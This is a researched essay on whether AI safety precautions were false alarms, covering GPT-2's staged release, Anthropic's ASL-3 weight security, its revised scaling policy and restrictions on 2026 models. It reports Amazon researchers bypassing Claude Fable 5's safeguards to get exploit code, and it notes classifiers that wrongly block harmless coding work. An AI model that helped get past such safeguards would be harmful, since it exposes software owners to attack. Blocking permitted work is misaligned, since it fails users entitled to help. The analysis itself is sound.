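|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | It was not sure that withholding the rest was right |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model of similar ability |
| August | 774 million | 50% | The full model would probably follow in a few months |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

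(OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It did not call the model "too dangerous to release", although that is the best-known description of OpenAI's view. TechCentral.ie's *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of 'malicious applications'* kept close to OpenAI's wording, but TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* used the better-known phrase. When the full model came out in November 2019, the security company Sophos wrote in *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* that the model's creators had "initially deemed" it too dangerous to release.

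The paraphrase has some basis, since a company that withholds a model because people might misuse it has decided that publishing it is too risky for now. But the paraphrase omits OpenAI's doubt about its own decision, and it turns a worry about where language models were heading into a firm judgment about GPT-2 itself, which is easier to refute.

OpenAI was partly responsible for the headlines. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reported that the company had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. The Next Web considered this normal practice, but it meant that many alarming stories appeared on the same day. David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, had also told Wired that someone with malicious intent could use the system to generate "high-quality fake news", according to The Week's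 *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?*

### What the delay taught OpenAI

OpenAI used the nine months to have outside researchers test some of its concerns. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. OpenAI said in August that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

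In November OpenAI drew a more reassuring conclusion from further Cornell results. People rated the credibility of text from the 355-million model at 6.07 out of 10, from the 774-million model at 6.72 and from the full model at 6.91. Because the last step added only 0.19 points, OpenAI reasoned that publishing the full model would add little to what anyone could already do with the version released in August. That reasoning was sensible for the final release, but it would not have justified the August one, which added 0.65 points. The survey also measured only whether people believed the text, not whether anyone would use it for propaganda.

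Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacism, jihadism, Marxism and anarchism, showing that extremists could adapt the model to their purposes.

GPT-2's output remained hard to detect. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of text from the full model, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone. Suppose a website checks 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written, and the detector also flags 5% of the human-written ones (an assumed figure). It would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, a false alarm ratio of 84%. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9% accuracy, the ratio in this example falls to about 9%.

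The research therefore supported OpenAI's view of what the model could do. By November, however, OpenAI had seen only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and no working code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

That finding is weak evidence about the full model, because most people couldn't get that version until November. The months before then mainly showed that the smaller versions had not caused noticeable trouble. A better test began when OpenAI let anyone download the full version.

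### Copies

OpenAI had expected others to reproduce GPT-2, and they did. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a similar one with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full report on the episode, describes how Connor Leahy decided to withhold his replication while students at Brown University published theirs.

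Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown group, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting the text they generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also thought the delay had achieved little because the work was so easy to copy, but she saw some value in the precedent.

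The open copy appeared by the end of August, so withholding the original delayed access to a model of that kind by about six months at most. OpenAI still waited until November to release the full model. It acknowledged that others had released larger models in the meantime, and said it had kept to its plan to give the field an example of a complete staged release. In those last months the restriction served mostly as practice, which can be useful, but a company that continues a restriction after it has stopped protecting much gives its critics an easy argument.

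### Publicity stunt or rehearsal?

On 15 February, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to attract media attention.

In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe set out this theory in more detail. Journalists give more coverage to AI that sounds dangerous, so by withholding the model OpenAI could attract sensational stories, which would make it better known and its safety work seem more valuable. As a non-profit, it might also receive more donations. Lowe, who had been an intern at OpenAI and knew some of the people involved, did not believe this was the main motive, but conceded that outsiders could not know. He noted that many researchers already resented OpenAI for its name,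 its media attention and its connection to Elon Musk.

Other critics objected to the secrecy. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* pointed out that other researchers could not fully verify or replicate the results. The secrecy also hurt OpenAI's case for caution, because the unreleased weights were the best evidence that its concern was justified. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up.

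People also disagreed about how dangerous the model was. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which it said stopped being a serious propaganda tool once people knew that photographs could be faked. It argued that publishing the model would likewise teach the public to be sceptical. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fakery had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

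Supporters mostly defended the delay as practice for more dangerous models. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group to which OpenAI belonged, called it "a useful experiment". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research and would have to create them if none existed. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence adopted a staged release for its own model, Grover, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

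Lowe made a different defence, arguing that OpenAI's question about how researchers should decide what to publish deserved an answer even if the company had asked it out of greed. He was disappointed that prominent researchers had responded with sarcasm, because students would learn from them to dismiss the subject.

### Right about the misuse, wrong about the date

Clark (2024) returned to the decision five years later, when he was working at Anthropic. He wrote in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that everything on OpenAI's list of misuses had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. People who defend the decision on these grounds say the warning was correct but early.

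Clark's own account is less generous to OpenAI. He thought the misuses it listed had so far mattered less than it expected, and that the most disruptive use of language models, mass-producing low-grade text to make money online, was not on its list. He blamed part of the error on imagining what "an evil OpenAI" would do. Few groups had comparable skill and money, so misuse became common only after tools such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for others to use.

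Whether GPT-2 counts as a false alarm depends on which models the warning covered and over what period. GPT-2 was not seriously misused within a year or so, but language models were misused within five years. OpenAI's announcement supports both readings, because the company withheld one model but wrote about language models in general. But a forecaster who can choose the deadline afterwards can never be wrong, so the fair test is whether GPT-2 itself was seriously misused within a year or so, since that was the model OpenAI withheld in 2019.

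Clark thinks people who understand a technology can often foresee what it will do, but have a poor record of predicting when it will happen, on what scale and with how much harm. This makes their forecasts a weak basis for present policy. He also conceded much of EFF's point. OpenAI had a study showing that people believed synthetic news articles, but it had no experiment to support its claim about impersonation, and that gap made its reasoning harder to trust.

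Another lesson was that developers can delay, but not prevent, access to a technology that quickly gets cheaper. Clark assumed that GPT-2 cost $100,000 to train in 2019 and estimated that the same training would cost about $500 in 2024. If the price fell steadily, it halved roughly every eight months, so it would have halved during the staged release. Delaying access is useful only if people use the time to prepare.

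Clark also suspected that the delay had backfired. OpenAI had broken with a norm of open publication, and he thought people built and released their own versions partly to prove it wrong. One of his three examples, Grover, fits badly, because its makers did not release their largest models at first and OpenAI had counted them among the groups that followed its lead. Fewer people would almost certainly have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it, since they could have downloaded it instead. So the number of copies doesn't show that the delay made the model more widely available. The delay may have spread the skill of building such models, which would matter more in the long run.

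By 2024 Clark had become wary of policies based on confident forecasts of danger. He increasingly disagreed with proposals for a worldwide pause, licences to develop AI and obstacles to releasing large open models. He argued that governments rarely give back powers, and that people who demand strong measures to save the future provoke opponents who fight for their rights in the present. He still supported one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

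OpenAI later became more critical of its decision. In a 2024 submission to the US government, it described the staged release as a reasonable response to uncertainty and said it felt confident publishing the weights after seeing no significant misuse. But The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 statement of its safety philosophy cited the GPT-2 delay as an example of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the staged release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

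Brundage argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already an example of the step-by-step approach OpenAI now recommends, and that it was reasonable given what people knew in 2019. The record from May onwards supports his first point, but in February OpenAI had committed only to discussing the matter again. The outcome is weak evidence about whether the caution was reasonable. OpenAI thought the model might be dangerous, and delaying publication of part of its work for nine months would have been justified to avoid even a modest chance of serious harm, if the delay could really have prevented it. The ease of replicating the model is a better argument against the decision than the lack of misuse.

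In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that people will remember only that OpenAI looked silly over GPT-2, without understanding why the decision was a mistake. They would then wait until harm is visible before responding to the next danger, and he expects that to be too late because AI is improving exponentially.

### Did anyone support later precautions less?

Many researchers clearly thought OpenAI's precaution was needless. It is much harder to show that they trusted OpenAI less because of it, or that lost trust weakened their support for a later precaution.

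One problem with the cry-wolf explanation is the timing. Villagers stop believing the shepherd boy after they arrive and find no wolf, but researchers were mocking OpenAI within a day or so of the announcement. They objected to its motives, its secrecy and its claim that the model was special. Had GPT-2 later proved dangerous, some of them might have apologised, but the initial backlash would have been the same. Clark's point about counter-reaction refers to this kind of backlash, which can follow a justified precaution as easily as a needless one.

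Nobody appears to have surveyed researchers' trust in OpenAI before and after the staged release. Even if a survey had found a fall, it would have been hard to attribute to the release, because people had other possible reasons to trust the company less by 2020. In the same year as the release, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, and critics also accused it of becoming secretive and overstating its achievements, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of a feature by the journalist Karen Hao.

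Developers' later decisions are mostly evidence against a general loss of support for limiting releases. Besides the Allen Institute, the AI company Hugging Face declined to release a large conversational model in May 2019, and in August the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that independent auditors examine models during staged releases, and proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that GPT-2 had caused debate but that others still recommended staged release.

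OpenAI itself became more restrictive. In 2020 it did not publish the weights of GPT-3, a far more capable model, and let people use it only through OpenAI's own service. It said this was safer because it could cut off access if people misused the model, but also that selling access would pay for its research. The commercial motive alone may explain the decision, so GPT-3 shows only that the ridicule of 2019 did not push OpenAI back towards openness.

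Evidence on the other side comes largely from inside the industry. Clark is the clearest example of someone whose support for strong measures fell after GPT-2, and he had helped raise the alarm. He describes the essay as part of a reckoning with his own role, though he also had five other years of experience to draw on. His doubts were about laws and forecasts, and he did not argue against protecting weights from theft. Less than a year later, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter security without knowing whether the model needed it.

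In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). This risk was close to the danger for which the company had withheld GPT-2, but there is no sign that GPT-2 was a reason for the change. OpenAI could have made it for many other reasons, including years of watching how people used its models.

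Sceptics cited GPT-2 against the AI warnings of 2026. This doesn't show that the story changed anyone's mind, since people who already distrust AI companies will look for examples. Researchers could test its influence by telling a random half of participants about GPT-2, then asking all of them whether they support a new security measure. They could also vary the wording, telling some people that OpenAI had called the model too dangerous and others that it had said it was unsure whether the model was dangerous. If only the first version lowered support, developers would have good reason to state their doubts more prominently.

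### Withholding a model and guarding it

GPT-2 is also an awkward precedent for weight security because the dispute was about publishing the model. Outside researchers bore much of the burden of the delay, since they could not study a model they would normally have received for free. Strict security around weights that a company never intended to publish instead slows down and inconveniences its own employees. A researcher who was angry at OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 could still want it to protect GPT-3's weights from theft.

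Staged release depends on keeping the unreleased weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted machines, and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, so the company lost its chance to watch for misuse before people had their own copies.

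## How can anyone tell that a security precaution was unneeded?

A tornado warning is easy to check afterward, because a tornado either touches down or doesn't. When a company guards a model's weights and no theft comes to light, it is much harder to tell whether the security was needed. The security may have stopped or deterred a thief, nobody may have tried to steal the weights, or someone may have copied them without the company noticing.

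Looking for thieves also can't show whether the model was worth guarding. That depends on how much harm the model could do in the wrong hands, which has proved nearly as hard to measure as theft is to detect. Nine months after Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, the company still had no clear answer.

### How little a quiet year shows

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance each year that a capable group tries to steal a company's weights. Strong security stops 90% of attempts, weak security stops 30%, and the company notices half of the thefts that succeed. The company has a 1% chance of discovering a theft in a given year with strong security and a 7% chance with weak security. Either way, it should expect a year without a known theft. Even five such years in a row would happen about 95% of the time with strong security and 70% with weak.

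With strong security, there is about an 18% chance that a year without a known theft is one in which the security stopped a thief. An executive who calls the precaution needless after such a year will usually be right that nobody attempted a theft, but cannot tell in which years somebody did.

A company can learn more by simulating attacks on its own systems. Anthropic hires outside specialists to do this, and also sets up decoys that reveal intruders. If the specialists can take the model weights under the old defences but not under the new ones, the new ones added protection, even if no real thief ever came. The exercise can't show how likely a real attempt was.

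### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars in the late 1990s finding and correcting these programs. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

New Year 2000 would have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been imaginary. But engineers could set the clock forward on an uncorrected program and watch what happened, a test that nobody guarding model weights has. Some programs did fail, so the bug was real. A few uncorrected errors also caused harm after the date passed. A computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that their babies had a low risk of Down's syndrome.

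Countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared much less for Y2K than the United States or Britain and hardly suffered more, which gave sceptics a better argument than the quiet New Year. Defenders replied that these countries relied less on old software, benefited from fixes that suppliers had made for other customers, and could repair minor failures afterwards. Both sides may be partly right. Correcting a bank's payment system was probably essential, while much of the money spent checking office equipment was probably wasted. Asking whether the precaution as a whole was needed is therefore too coarse for a programme with thousands of parts, or for a security programme with a hundred controls.

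### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Health and environmental regulators face similar disputes about whether their precautions were needed. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) tried to count the genuine false alarms. Its literature search and expert interviews found 88 cases that someone had described as overregulation or a needless scare, most of them supplied by a few authors.

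Hansen and Tickner, two of the three researchers, later described the method in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency. A case qualified only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", which begins at 67% on the scale they used, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified. The table shows how the others were classified.

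| Category | Why the case went there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk (about a third of cases) | Evidence shows that the danger existed | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" (about a third) | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | Regulators took no action | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The critics looked at only one of several harms | Nuclear power |
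| Trade-off between risks | Reducing one danger could have increased another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm (4 cases) | Regulators acted, and the suspected risk was not real | Warning labels on saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the genuine false alarms were the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, a 1971 government decision to have farmers plant extra maize in case a plant disease returned, and American regulators' reluctance to allow irradiated food. Hansen and Tickner do not think all of these decisions were mistakes. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and when the labels were added, nobody could have known that scientists would later think the way it did so was irrelevant to humans.

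Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the three researchers' attempt to count but rejected their method. He argued that they labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he said, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as proof of cause. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as "real".

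The undecided cases are a problem even if Cox is wrong about the others. Harmlessness is very hard to prove, so a count of false alarms that requires strong evidence of it will come out low. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If regulators had acted in all of the undecided cases, and none of the risks turned out to be real, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33.

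Four out of 88 is also not a false alarm ratio, because the researchers started from precautions that somebody had already criticised, or from scares that never led to a precaution, not from a list of everything regulators did. The count therefore can't support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. It does show that people often call a precaution needless before the evidence is in, or when nobody took one.

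### What Anthropic could not rule out

The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 would fall among the undecided cases. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below that threshold. But that model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, so the company decided to protect its next frontier model whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the protections ready before they were essential and expected to need practice running them.

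Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. It applied the precaution selectively, releasing a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the older ASL-2 standard.

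One half of ASL-3 restricted what users could get from the model, mainly through software that blocks conversations about making biological weapons. The other half protected the weights, with more than 100 new controls. An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Company computers ran only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code needed extra reviews.

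The least conventional measure limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because a model's weights are a very large file, slowing the transfer gives the security team much longer to notice a theft. If the weights took up one terabyte (an assumed size), copying them out would take under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

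Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not against states that single the company out or employees with privileged access to the model weights. A theft by such a state or employee would show that Anthropic had chosen a level of protection too low to stop that thief, not that the precaution had been pointless.

Anthropic was still testing Opus 4 and wrote that it "may remove or adjust" the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It did not say which test result would be enough or when it would decide.

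### Critics wanted more, not less

Some critics of the announcement said Anthropic had done too little. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a May 2025 post, objected that the company had once promised detailed warning signs for the next level, ASL-4, but that its current policy lacked them. It asked what a commitment was worth if the company could withdraw it without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that changes followed a defined process and needed the board's approval.

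Press coverage left out much of Anthropic's uncertainty. According to the same post, TIME reported that Opus 4 had triggered the safeguards after evaluators found it might be able to help novices build biological weapons. That is close to what Anthropic said, but a reader could easily take it for a finding of danger, much as headlines had presented OpenAI's doubts about GPT-2 as a firm conclusion.

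Other developers gave the precaution some support by copying part of it. Anthropic (2026) reported that some companies had since introduced similar software to block help with biological weapons. They may have had their own reasons, but they would have been less likely to pay for such a system if they had thought Anthropic's was absurd.

The most detailed criticism of the security measures came from Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he calls the limits on outgoing data a reasonable bet, but thinks Anthropic could probably have met the less demanding reading of its security standard without them. He also worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer against all kinds of attack.

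A security measure can be unnecessary because there was no danger or because other measures already dealt with it, so a measure used for Opus 4 could have been unneeded even if the model was dangerous. Testers can investigate the second possibility by switching off one control and trying to steal a dummy file. Employees who complain about overcaution may well have that possibility in mind, in which case evidence about the model's abilities wouldn't address their complaint.

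### Did later evidence settle it?

In February 2026, more than nine months after the safeguards took effect, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It couldn't show that the risk was low either. The company's models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the results were no longer reassuring. But a model that can answer exam questions about viruses may not be much help to someone working in a laboratory.

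Trials in real laboratories should be more informative, and Anthropic supported a large one. Anthropic described the results as still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The saccharin case was different because scientists eventually understood the substance they had started with. By the time anyone knows what Opus 4 could do, few people will have a practical reason to ask. Anthropic never used its option to return to the older standard, and its newer models needed the protections at least as much.

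OpenAI has twice taken a similar step. Its safety policy requires stronger safeguards for a model rated "High" in a dangerous field. In July 2025 it gave that rating for biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other software by itself. In February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, as the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Both times OpenAI called the decision precautionary and did not claim definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level.

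No published result appears to show whether ChatGPT agent could really have helped a novice make a weapon. The rating of GPT-5.3-Codex looks better in hindsight, because OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the still higher Critical level about seven months later. That shows that OpenAI was right to expect dangerous hacking abilities soon, but not that GPT-5.3-Codex had them. People who defend the GPT-2 decision by pointing to later language models also treat evidence about a later model as evidence about an earlier one.

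Anthropic acted early partly to gain practice, and later models can help show whether that practice was useful. Such practice is useful if the next model needs the same protection, even if the first model was harmless. Executives should count that benefit, but not as evidence that the first model was dangerous, because then no precaution could ever turn out to be premature.

Cybersecurity ratings should be easier to check than biological ones. Testers can point a model at a practice network and see within days whether it breaks in, while biological tests involve recruiting novices and supervising them in a laboratory for months. A practice network lacks the defenders and surprises of a real one, so the results won't be perfect, but testers can get them while the model is still in use.

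### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy. The original 2023 version required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new version contains no such general promise. This would be a real case of a needless lockdown leading to less protection later if executives had weakened the policy because they concluded that the Opus 4 safeguards were excessive.

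Anthropic gave a different reason for the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive made the same point to TIME, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

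Anthropic added that governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the protections it had planned for more capable models, such as security against the most capable states, which RAND had judged unattainable. It called the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, and in the new policy it promises to maintain or improve those protections. It now recommends that the whole industry adopt security good enough to stop most state attackers, but no longer promises to achieve this alone.

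Anthropic's remaining reason is closer to the cry-wolf problem. The company had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act too. Instead it was in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show that the risk was either low or high. It took the precaution anyway, but its uncertainty weakened the case for others to do the same. Outsiders could be unmoved by the Opus 4 safeguards without thinking they were a false alarm, simply because Anthropic wasn't sure about the risk.

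Karnofsky, who led the revision, worried about credibility. He wrote that if Anthropic slowed down alone without convincing evidence, people would mostly see it as "crying wolf", and he feared that safety rules with heavy burdens and modest benefits would provoke a backlash. He was also unsure whether the effort spent on preventing misuse of Opus 4 had been worth it. So concern about overcaution influenced him, but he was predicting how people would react to a future pause, not describing trust that Anthropic had already lost through a false alarm.

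Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated the Opus 4 safeguards, which is also evidence against the safeguards being the cause. He may have become more convinced afterwards, and companies don't always publish their real reasons, especially when a change helps them commercially. But competition and feasibility are enough to explain the decision, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic thought the safeguards had proved unnecessary.

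Karnofsky describes another effect of the old rules that could distort the evidence. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have required a burdensome slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company reached any unreasonable conclusions. When a precaution is very burdensome, a company has a motive not to find the danger that would trigger it, and people who later count its false alarms and misses will be relying on records made under that pressure.

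Anthropic did lose trust when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, but for breaking a promise rather than for a false alarm. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. But many people had understood the pledge as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treated the revision as a question of trust.

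Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable, because they would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't keep. Their reaction suggests that a broken commitment need not destroy a company's credibility if the company explains it openly. But they are specialists who read the policy closely, and most people will have seen only a headline.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

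A company could reduce these disputes by stating, when it takes a precaution, what would end it. Anthropic took a first step by saying that it might remove the safeguards from Opus 4, which made a later reversal look like part of the plan rather than an admission of error. But a promise to reconsider does little unless someone has to do it by a certain date. Without a deadline, a precaution can continue simply because nobody wants to end it.

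A fuller condition would specify the test, the result that counts as reassuring, the person who decides and the date. It would also cover what happens if the test is inconclusive, which is the most likely outcome. In that case, the company might keep the protections for another six months, drop the measures that tests had shown to be redundant, and publish its reasons.

Developers could also help by stating a probability. A developer that "cannot rule out" a danger might think its chance is 2% or 60%, so outsiders can't score the statement. If developers gave probabilities, independent testers could eventually check their calibration over several models and expose any whose warnings never came true, or who gave low probabilities to models that later proved dangerous.

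Weight security should be harder to relax than limits on what users can ask. If Anthropic relaxed the software that blocks dangerous conversations and later found that this was a mistake, it could reverse the change. But if thieves took the model's weights while security around them was relaxed, tightening it again would not recover the weights. Relaxing weight security may not save much either, since most of the same controls will be protecting the next model.

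A company can justify relaxing security on a model's weights without settling whether the model was ever dangerous. It can do so once anyone can legally download another model that is at least as capable in the areas that caused concern, and whose users can remove any safeguards. Stealing the older model would then give a weapons maker nothing new. The company might still guard its weights for commercial reasons, but there would no longer be a safety reason for special restrictions. Outsiders could check this by testing the two models side by side.

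## Were the warnings about AI models in 2026 believed?

AI developers issued much graver warnings in 2026 than OpenAI had over GPT-2, and most Americans took the danger seriously. In a September poll, nearly two thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and only about a quarter thought the industry's leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. If earlier false alarms had ruined developers' credibility, we would expect many more people to have dismissed the warnings.

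The year 2026 is a poor test of the cry-wolf effect. Models had become far more capable, AI agents had broken into real companies, and AI had become a political issue. People therefore had new reasons to worry, unrelated to whether developers' earlier warnings had been right.

### Claude Mythos and the memory of GPT-2

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public. It said the model could find flaws in a wide range of programs, operating systems and browsers. Some were zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's makers don't yet know about. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

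Commentators soon brought up GPT-2. The columnist Parmy Olson, in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, wrote that when OpenAI eventually released the model, "nothing happened" except that people grew more curious about the company. She also pointed to the share offering that Anthropic was preparing. But she found the evidence about Mythos unsettling, and conceded that without insight into the model, it was hard to tell how much Anthropic was exaggerating.

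Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company Middle East. Critics had accused OpenAI of much the same thing in 2019. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so his remark is no more reliable than Anthropic's announcement as evidence of how real the danger was.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and had no product to sell, ran Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step cyberattack. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and a simulation can't show how the model would do against alert defenders. But the result made it hard to argue that Anthropic had made up the ability. OpenAI had no comparable result to offer its critics in February 2019.

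In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is built on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted successor to Mythos Preview, but has much stronger safeguards, which block most of the hacking help that had worried Anthropic. The release of a model of the same class two months after the April warning therefore doesn't show that the warning was needless, though someone who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that it was.

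### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after it was imposed. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

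The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompt, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply, but called the order a misunderstanding. The letter it received at 5:21 that afternoon gave no details of the security concern.

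In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that the danger was small. It reports that all eight of the other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers no new capability.

No official appears to have said that the suspension was unnecessary. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had used the time to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Officials can therefore say that the suspension produced a safer model, though Anthropic can reply that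 blocking the technique achieves little if weaker models do the same work without any bypass.

The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic's side of this argument, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, Fable was well protected before the suspension. The episode was probably a false alarm, but anyone counting false alarms carefully would have to list it as undecided.

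The fix also produced false alarms. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users had complained. The new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging work even more often.

In this case the government raised the alarm and Anthropic thought it excessive, so a cry-wolf effect would have made the company less cooperative. Instead, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a law set out a fair and transparent process. Anthropic may have cooperated for reasons other than trust in the government's judgement. Bove points out that the company relied on federal contracts and had just filed for a share offering, which another shutdown could have derailed.

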